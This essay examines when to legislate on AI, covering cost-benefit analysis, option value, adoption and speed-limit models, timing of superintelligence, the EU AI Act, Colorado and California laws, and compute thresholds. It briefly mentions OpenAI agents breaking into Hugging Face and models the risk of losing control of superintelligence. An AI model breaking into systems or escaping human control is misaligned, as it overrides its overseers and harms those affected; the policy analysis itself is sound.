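Some lawyers would avoid these calculations by relying on the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Hardly anyone disagrees with that, partly because "cost-effective" leaves open the difficult question of which measures are worth their cost.

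Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should restrict an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, comes close to this position by putting the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity".

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is already a general principle of international law. They say that this principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI because of the possible risk of extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact meaning. A court that accepted the obligation would still have to decide whether a reporting law was enough or a ban was required.

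The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation creates risks of its own, so a principle that forbids anything that poses even an unproven risk also forbids the regulation. A government that blocks a new drug protects patients from side effects but leaves others exposed to the disease. Sunstein argued that people overlook this because they notice some dangers much more readily than others. Blocking AI could likewise prevent medical advances that would have saved lives.

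Sunstein still defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. If regulators can estimate probabilities, they should give full weight to unlikely disasters and may pay something extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. If they can't, it may be reasonable to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, provided the precaution doesn't cost too much or create a comparable disaster of its own.

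Safety testing and incident reports easily meet both conditions. A permanent ban on superintelligence is a harder case, since it could sacrifice a great deal of economic growth and medical progress. Whether a ban would also create a comparable disaster depends on whether a hostile government that built superintelligence first could control it, and supporters and critics of a ban disagree about that. Sunstein's principle therefore doesn't settle their argument, but it does give sceptics a reason to accept less burdensome measures.

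John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued against regulation of this kind in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He thought people feared uncontrollable machines because they wrongly assumed that machines would share human malevolence. He also thought governments could not enforce an international ban, because AI matters too much to military power. He wanted them to fund research on "friendly" AI instead, and expected better AI to help people foresee other dangers.

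His first argument is less convincing now, since malice played no part in the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. His doubts about enforcement remain serious, although the largest training runs need data centers that are hard to hide. His proposal for public funding of safety research has held up best, since Shulman and Thornley also recommend it. But a government can pay for better safety tests and also require companies to use them, so funding and regulation are not the alternatives he suggests.

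### Who bears the harm, and when

The $84 billion in lost wages averages about $250 per American. A 1-in-57,000 cut in everyone's risk of dying is also worth $250 to each person, so the two count equally in the total. But the displaced workers lose $84,000 each, and most other people lose nothing. Cost-benefit analysis as agencies usually practice it adds up dollars regardless of who gains or loses them.

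It also gives some workers' losses less weight than others'. A cleaner who earns $30,000 loses half as many dollars as an office worker on $60,000, though she probably has less in savings and finds the loss harder to bear. Federal guidance issued in 2023 let agencies give more weight to losses suffered by poorer people, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

A layoff hurts people now, while many forecasters place the worst AI risks decades away. At a discount rate of 7%, a death in thirty years counts for about an eighth as much as a death today, and at 2% it counts for a little over half. Discounting most affects children, who have the most years to lose and can't vote. Jones found that counting just one future generation the size of the present one raised the optimal level of spending on reducing AI risk from 15.8% of output to 29.5%.

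Most of the people at risk from a catastrophe live outside the country whose lawmakers are weighing it. American agencies, for example, usually count only American lives, which leaves out about 96% of humanity. Growiec and Prettner expect a handful of political leaders and company executives to decide whether to take the risk, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to gamble.

A legislature could tax the companies that profit from automation and pay each displaced worker the $84,000, but nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction. Still, a policy passes the standard test if those who gain from it could afford to compensate those who lose, even if they never do. California's new laws would give the 60 dismissed call handlers no share of what their company saves.

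## When is it better to legislate early, and when to wait?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described a problem with controlling new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time those effects are obvious, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

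An employer who gives its clerks AI assistants this year can withdraw the assistants next month, but in ten years it may have no clerks who know how to work without them. Superintelligence could be much worse, because people who lost control of it couldn't change it. Cost-benefit comparisons of passing a law and not passing it don't account for decisions becoming harder to reverse, because they leave out the option of deciding later.

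### Option value

Two papers published in 1974 explained why delaying a decision can be valuable. In one, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. A government can develop preserved land later, but it can't restore land it has developed. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has extra value because it leaves both choices open.

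A planner who replaces every uncertain future benefit with its average will therefore develop too much land, even if she doesn't mind risk, because the average leaves out her chance to act on later news. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion and called it the "irreversibility effect". The effect occurs only if one choice closes off another and useful news arrives during the wait, since waiting without news only delays the benefits.

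### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields benefits of $10 billion in each of two periods. With probability *p* it proves harmful and causes a permanent loss of $100 billion. The legislature can allow it now or hold it back for one period, during which researchers learn for certain whether it is harmful.

Allowing the technology now is worth 10 + 10 − 100*p*. If the legislature waits, it gives up the first 10 and then allows the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 10 × (1 − *p*). Waiting is better when 10 − 10*p* is more than 20 − 100*p*, or when *p* exceeds 1/9 (about 11%).

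The legislature should wait when *p* is between 11% and 20%, even though the technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Allowing it now has a positive value whenever *p* is below 20%, but waiting can be worth more. At 15%, allowing it now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 8.5. All of the value of waiting comes from learning, since without new information the legislature would face the same odds with only one period of benefits left and would refuse the technology.

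Now suppose the harm is only 5 and the legislature can withdraw the technology after one period. Allowing it now adds 10 − 5*p* in the first period and leaves the second unchanged, so it is always better than waiting. But reversibility alone doesn't guarantee this result. If the technology could do harm of 20 before the legislature withdrew it, waiting would be better whenever *p* was above one half.

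The example also assumes that the legislature learns something by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans objects that some harms show up only when people use a technology. If the permanent loss of 100 is such a harm, the legislature learns nothing about it by waiting, and should either allow the technology now or refuse it.

A trial can do better than either full use or refusal. Suppose a tenth of the country uses the technology for one period, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible loss, and the trial shows whether the technology would cause the loss. The trial is then worth 11 − 19*p*, which is more than either alternative when *p* is between 11% and 58%. But if even a small trial could cause the whole loss, it would always be worth 9 less than full use, because it would carry the full risk for a tenth of the first period's benefit.

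| Value when the chance of harm is 15% | Allow now | Wait one period | Try on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of 100, and waiting reveals it | 5 | 8.5 | 8.15 |
| Loss of 5, and the legislature can withdraw the technology | 17.75 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Permanent loss of 100, which only use reveals | 5 | 0 | 8.15 |
| The same, but a trial could cause the whole loss | 5 | 0 | −4 |

A new AI tutor for schools probably belongs in the third row, and a system that might escape human control in the fourth. The fourth row is the worst for a legislature because the only choices are to accept the risk or refuse the system. A safe way to study the danger would move the system to the first row. At a 50% chance of harm, that would raise the value of the legislature's best choice from 0 to 5, which is a good reason to fund safety research.

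### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023), applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model treats as a disaster. Some of the sectors using it then can't switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become.

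Society learns about a new technology's risk simply as time passes without a disaster. In one example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower the estimate to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and to speed up adoption as confidence grows. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years.

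If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The paper's most surprising result is that faster improvement can slow adoption. A technology that improves faster would do more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a few years of delay matter relatively little. The result doesn't hold at every date, because early on a faster-improving technology also pulls ahead of the old one sooner, which favors adoption.

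Without regulation, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a social media company can profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector, but it would need to know a great deal about each one. A cruder rule would let low-damage sectors adopt AI freely and bar the most dangerous ones from using it until a set date.

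The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and real adoption has been much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also acknowledge that learning may depend on how widely people use the technology.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a technology whose harms can be discovered through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy using it. Suppose it brings benefits of 10 a period and, if harmful, damage of 20 a period, and ignore discounting. A government that couldn't learn from use would allow the technology only if the chance of harm were below one half. A government that can learn and withdraw the technology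 should allow full use up to a chance of two thirds, because full use would reveal any harm after one period.

If the government can't withdraw the technology, the best choice depends on how likely it initially thinks harm is. Learning makes an optimistic government more cautious and a pessimistic one more willing to allow some use. At a 40% chance of harm, a government that would otherwise have allowed full use should allow only three quarters of that. At 52%, one that would otherwise have refused should allow a little under half. Gans's January 2024 draft misprints some of the formulas, so these figures are calculated from its payoffs.

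Whether to follow Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works for drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they do in tests. It works less well when people change their behavior in response to what is being tested. Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools might find that chatbots harm learning but be unable to remove them. Gans worries that a short test would show students losing motivation but miss the personal tutoring that might help them later.

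Job losses are closer to Gans's case, since laboratory tests cannot show whether employers will stop hiring graduates. Dangerous abilities are closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's, since developers can test for some of them before release, though these tests have known weaknesses. Gans also finds that a government that spends more on limiting the damage, through retraining or better cybersecurity, has less need to rush adoption to learn.

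### An adjustable speed limit

A regulator may not know which kind of learning to expect, and the company usually knows more than she does. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that protects society even then. In their model, a company decides each period how far to scale up a technology and can't scale back down. It learns by scaling up and by waiting. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it either ignores some of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains.

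Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator changes as evidence arrives. She sets the cap at the speed she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and knew only what she knows now. The company may go slower without penalty. They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, regardless of how the company learns.

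The proof assumes that the company likes risk more than society does. If such a company still chooses to go slower than the cap, it has seen evidence that would make society want to slow down too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the company saw, and needs the cap only to stop it from going faster than her own evidence justifies.

Under some rules, a regulator would later prefer to abandon the policy, and the company could plan around that. This matters to legislatures because they can't bind their successors. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among rules with the same worst-case guarantee, only the speed limit avoids this problem. In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the rule with the best guarantee combined a hard quota on experiments with a fixed tax on risky research.

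The result doesn't determine where to set the limit, and it assumes that the regulator can measure and enforce the limit. The model also has only one company, so no foreign competitor can overtake it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was premature, because the more powerful systems built since then had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. Their paper is dated June 2, 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Under their approach, the regulator would take such news into account when she next set the limit.

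### How long to wait for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom measures the harm of waiting by its effect on the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

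That limit depends on the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The choice between launching now and never launching is also artificial, because a government could wait while safety research lowers the risk.

The model's results on timing are more moderate. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year and lose their chance of a much longer life. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, with no discounting, waiting is worthwhile only while safety research cuts the risk by about two percentage points a year. At an 80% risk, a cut of less than half a point a year is enough to justify waiting, because a launch would probably end in catastrophe.

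Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest when researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. If he is right, a law that slows research now is an inefficient way to improve safety, but a legal power to delay release would be useful. The legislature would still need to create that power early, because the pause would start as soon as the system was ready.

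He also models safety tests. When the tests are informative, the best policy is to launch soon if they go well and keep waiting if they don't, rather than to set a date in advance. This policy helps only if the people in charge would let a failed test stop a launch.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause can backfire. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse the next one when they need it. Chips and better methods may accumulate during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A short moratorium may also become permanent.

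The most serious objection to Bostrom's model is that it leaves out everyone not yet born. They would never live if humanity went extinct, but a delay of a few decades would do most of them very little harm. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately and writes that his analysis doesn't imply particular policies by itself. In his model, older people usually gain most from speed because they have the least time to wait. The mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds this case for rushing abhorrent, and he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

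### Promising both safety and speed

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University (not the Gans of the adoption model), asks what a government that slows AI could honestly promise, and examines two options. One is a ceiling on the monthly chance of losing control of AI. The other is a limit on how late any advance may arrive, so that a rival country doesn't overtake. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a ceiling of 1% a month for each company, and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

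Whether a government can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In Gan's example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control.

Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's assumed productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. With a year's delay, they have 30 months in total. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, they can't finish in time, and the government must break one of its promises.

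Gan then describes a plan that can work, in which the company spends the first year entirely on safety and then follows its original schedule a year late. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, development now needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety. The company can keep both promises this way if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

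At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of losing control. Customers would get no AI services from the company for 30 months and would lose 13% of the services' value over five years. That is a small sacrifice if the 75% figure is right, but it would be politically difficult.

All these numbers rest on the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. It supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the year's lead and the estimate that regulation could cut the risk to 40%, which Gan used to work out the productivity of safety research. Gan notes that the median risk in surveys of AI researchers is only 5% to 10%. He also finds that starting from a lower risk doesn't change the 57% and 69% if the government lowers the ceiling in proportion.

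Some of Gan's results are useful without the exact numbers. A monthly ceiling on risk is much weaker than it sounds. The one in his example, 4.9% a month for the whole industry, would allow a total risk of up to 77% over 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because people spend longer exposed to risky models. In his example, limiting the computing power for capability research would add 5.4 percentage points to the risk.

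Gan also estimates roughly how much bad timing matters. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of the early lessons became obsolete, the best time to start a one-year pause would be about nine months into the 18-month period. Starting then would leave a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting at the beginning. In his main scenario, a pause that began in the last month or so would increase the risk. If that pattern is right, starting somewhat early does less harm than starting too late, though Gan's model doesn't include Bostrom's worry about using up public patience.

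### Undoing a law

In most of these models, the technology is hard to undo but the planner can change the rules at will, which legislatures can't do. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) call statutes "sticky" in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. Companies reorganize around a new rule, and the people who manage compliance acquire an interest in keeping it. Agencies acquire the same interest, since few departments ask Congress to abolish them. In National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), Kevin Frazier adds that legislators defend old laws to protect their own reputations.

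The two-period example also applies to laws. Suppose a law prevents 10 of harm in each period, but with probability *p* it is badly designed and causes a permanent loss of 100 in growth and medical progress. The legislature should wait for better information if *p* is above 1/9. If a bad law would cause a loss of only 5 and the legislature could repeal it after one period, the legislature should pass the law now.

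A duty to report serious incidents is relatively cheap and easy to repeal. A company that has built a reporting system loses little if Congress ends the duty. A licensing department with its own staff, budget and criminal penalties is much harder to remove, so its sponsors need better evidence before creating it.

A ban on superintelligence is the difficult case because both the ban and superintelligence itself are hard to undo. Congress could still repeal a ban it came to regret, though the delay would have meant losing years of benefits and, on Bostrom's assumptions, many lives. Nobody could reverse a loss of control over superintelligence. This difference favors the ban, provided that the danger is real and the ban would work.

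Gans's point about learning through use also applies to laws. Legislators can't test in a laboratory whether auditors will catch a careless developer, so they can only find out by trying the rule somewhere. Trying it in a narrow state law is less risky than trying it nationally, unless national companies follow the state law everywhere.

### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. In his testimony to the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, he warned that Americans would be "shooting ourselves in the foot" with heavy early regulation. He objected particularly to California and New York setting rules that companies would have to follow across the country.

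Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that legislators don't yet know which uses of AI will matter most, so they write rules for the products they can see. Those rules may favor today's designs over safer ones that nobody has invented yet. He also argues that an early mistake does more harm than a late one, because advances in AI lead to advances elsewhere. As evidence, he cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that innovation in medical implants dropped sharply when suppliers of the raw materials faced more legal risk.

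Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on courts. If a chatbot defames someone or a machine injures a worker, judges can apply existing rules on defamation, negligence and defective products without defining AI. Lawsuits also reveal facts that no legislature could have predicted. Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts can be slow, but prefer that to locking a mistake into law.

The implant research doesn't adequately support Dickinson and Frazier's preference for courts over statutes. The suppliers feared liability in court, the system Dickinson and Frazier want to rely on, and Congress later passed a statute to protect them. The research is good evidence that legal risk can discourage innovation, but it doesn't show that lawsuits discourage it less than statutes do.

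*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents and then answers an argument for waiting that also applies to superintelligence. On this argument, if people can't control superintelligence, earlier preparations for its other effects will be wasted, and if they can, superintelligence will help with those effects. By the same reasoning, searching for drugs by hand makes little sense if an AI will soon find them much faster. But even on this view, people must first solve the problem of keeping superintelligence under control.

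Waiting to legislate has option value only if somebody is learning in the meantime. Frazier (2025) partly accepts this in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, where he wants Congress to arrange for developers to share information and for a federal center to compile reports on AI projects. Yet he also criticizes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act for their rigid definitions. Those definitions may well become outdated, but both laws also require safety plans and incident reports, which are the kind of evidence he wants.

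The most important reply to Thierer and Frazier is that their argument assumes errors are recoverable. Frazier writes that good experimentation tolerates errors that are "small and diverse" and learns from them. Many errors with AI at work are of this kind. One employer buys a bad scheduling tool, others notice, and the vendor fixes it or loses customers. Workers who never get a first job are a harder case because they may not make up the lost years, but a later government can still help them.

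When thousands of companies rely on the same few models, their errors become less diverse, because one flaw can appear across many of them at once. Some errors may also be too large for a court to remedy. No AI company could pay damages on the scale of what COVID-19 cost, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a company from risking a disaster that large, and nothing if no one survived to sue.

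Dickinson and Frazier allow for narrow, temporary statutes where AI creates "truly novel, systemic risks", so they disagree with supporters of frontier-model laws mainly about whether such risks have already emerged. Collingridge's own remedy was to introduce technologies in small steps and keep them flexible, so that people could correct mistakes cheaply, and to avoid any technology that didn't allow this. AI assistants in an office can meet that standard if the employer keeps some staff who can work without them, but a system that nobody could switch off would fail it.

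## What has happened to laws made early, and to laws made late?

Between 2021 and 2024 the European Union, Colorado and California each drafted broad rules for AI with little experience to draw on. The EU has since postponed a large part of its law, and Colorado has replaced its own. California's governor vetoed the state's bill and signed a milder one a year later. The record for older technologies is longer and includes rules that came too late.

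### The EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, most AI products did one job each, so the draft regulated particular uses of AI. It banned a few, such as scoring citizens on their behavior, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones. The Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

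ChatGPT came out nineteen months later and did not fit this scheme. The same model could screen applicants, tutor a child or write advertisements, and its developer could not know which. Legislators therefore added rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it for dangers and report serious incidents.

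The technology then changed again. Developers began to get large gains from extra computation while a model is in use, and to release models in a stream of updates, as Leicht points out in *A Moving Target*. Rules written for one big training run followed by one release no longer matched how companies worked, and European officials had to adapt them through a code of practice.

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies needed technical standards to show them how to comply, but these were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives both delays as reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's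 *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the original date practically impossible to meet.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that high-risk duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with two fixed dates as the latest possible starts, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Legislators dropped the confirmation step and made the two fixed dates the start dates. The European Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Duties for hiring, credit, education and similar uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the dates no longer depend on the standards. If the standards are late again, companies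 will face the same difficulty as before.

The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money that companies ignoring the deadline had saved, which gives companies a reason to ignore the next one. The delay also exempts more products than it seems to, because most systems already on the market when the duties begin fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. A tool for sorting job applications that goes on sale in November 2027 could escape the duties for years.

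The postponement therefore affected the part of the Act that deals with harm to job applicants, borrowers and students. The rules for general-purpose models, which are closer to the debate about future risks, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The difference is partly administrative, because one EU office supervises the fairly small number of companies that develop general-purpose models, while the high-risk duties apply to employers, banks and schools in 27 countries.

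Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time, leaving in place a law that demands too much of high-risk systems. But the same amendment made one substantive change quickly, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban takes effect in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the package.

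### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's act required developers of high-risk AI and the businesses using it to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but told legislators he feared it would hamper innovation. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed it by five months.

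Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the act violated freedom of speech and burdened interstate commerce. A judge approved an agreement to suspend enforcement before the end of the month. A replacement bill appeared within days, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to National Law Review. The new law drops the general duty of care and sets narrower obligations for businesses that use automated technology in important decisions. These obligations start in January 2027, so Coloradans will have waited more than two and a half years for duties specific to AI.

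Texas legislators began with a similar bill in December 2024 but narrowed it before passing it the following June. The law, in force since January 2026, mostly forbids intentional misconduct, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. If a hiring tool rejects older applicants because of a flaw that nobody intended, the ban probably doesn't apply. Texas avoided Colorado's false start partly by leaving out unintended discrimination, which Colorado had set out to address.

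### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, the bill that Scott Wiener defended against Zoe Lofgren, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and advised against relying on training computation alone.

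Wiener's SB 53 follows much of that advice and omits SB 1047's liability for failing to prevent harm. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. No AI catastrophe happened during that year, and the second bill faced far less opposition. The delay therefore seems to have done little damage, though one year without a disaster is weak evidence about a bill aimed at rare disasters.

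SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It requires a state department to review the definition every year from 2027 and recommend changes, which the legislature may ignore. The vetoed bill was more flexible on this point, because it would have let a state agency change the number itself from 2027.

### Why compute thresholds aged

Training computation appealed to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which no known model had reached at the time. The EU chose a threshold of 10^25 a few weeks later.

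On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. These included some models that had advanced the frontier, and some had taken far fewer operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the scope of regulation. SB 1047 used the same number, so it would presumably not have covered the break-in either.

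Better methods explain part of this. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 by the end of 2026, which is less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's.

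Another part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. It comes after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies use it to agree on limits for the pace of development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but pointed to drawbacks, since loss does not register the effect of reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability:

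| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to improve performance with computation.

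Even so, the thresholds still have some effect. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so its largest ones may well exceed 10^26. SB 53 binds a developer with even one such model. backslashN's post raised a harder problem for treaties that rely on monitoring large data centers. Anthropic's figure reportedly includes the computation used after pretraining, so a country could perhaps train a frontier model on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice.

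Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. But if training methods keep improving at their historical pace, a tenfold cut makes up for only a little over two years of progress. The lower threshold would also cover older and weaker models that needed a lot of computation.

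Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively, though he favors transparency rules and opposed a moratorium on state laws. The thresholds support his conclusion, but they also show how transparency rules can fail, because a company does not have to report on a model that the law's definition leaves out.

### Home taping, genetic engineering and apps

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a common example of premature law. Record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of albums. Congress required the recorders to include a chip that blocked copies of copies, and charged manufacturers a royalty on machines and blank media. Digital tape never caught on with consumers. People copied music on computers instead, which the act did not cover, and in 1999 an appeals court ruled that it did not cover an early portable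 MP3 player either. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, write that personal computers made the act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, and they think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight.

The act did little damage, though. It cost the makers of an unpopular machine some money and failed to protect the music industry. A premature law like this wastes legislators' time and may leave them believing they have solved a problem.

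Rules on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, turned out better. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments because a modified bacterium might spread a disease. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume work under safeguards matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required researchers with federal grants to do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories, and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning genes for powerful toxins.

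Government scientists then tested this fear by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, and found that the bacteria almost never infected mice. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed prior approval. Congress had considered more than a dozen bills and passed none, so the agency could loosen its rules without Congress having to repeal a law.

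The guidelines still hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment. Genentech made its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover, and produced human insulin first. Paul Berg, who helped organize Asilomar, wrote in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments without any known hazard to public health. His co-signatory James Watson came to regard the alarm as a mistake. The safety record is consistent with both views, since the experiments may have been safe all along.

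Asilomar is a limited model for AI because the biologists had advantages that AI regulators lack. One agency paid for much of the research, few companies yet had money at stake, and scientists could study the danger in a sealed laboratory. Testing whether an AI system would escape human control is much harder.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, is the best-measured of these cases. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by about half. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the law reduces what consumers gain from apps by about a third in the long run.

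Many of the vanished apps had few users, and some may have depended on the data collection that the law meant to stop. The study does not measure the value of privacy, and it lacks a clean comparison group because developers everywhere sell to Europeans. It is still a strong reason to be wary of broad rules that bind small firms, because it is hard to predict which new apps will become popular. Halving the number of new apps probably deprives users of some good ones. A broad AI law could discourage new products in the same way.

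### Social media and asbestos

In 1998, early in the internet's history, Congress required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Social media companies responded by setting a minimum age of 13, which children could evade by entering a false birth year. Over the next two decades, Congress passed no general law on how the platforms treated teenagers. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. In 2024 the Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3, but it expired without a vote in the House. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts.

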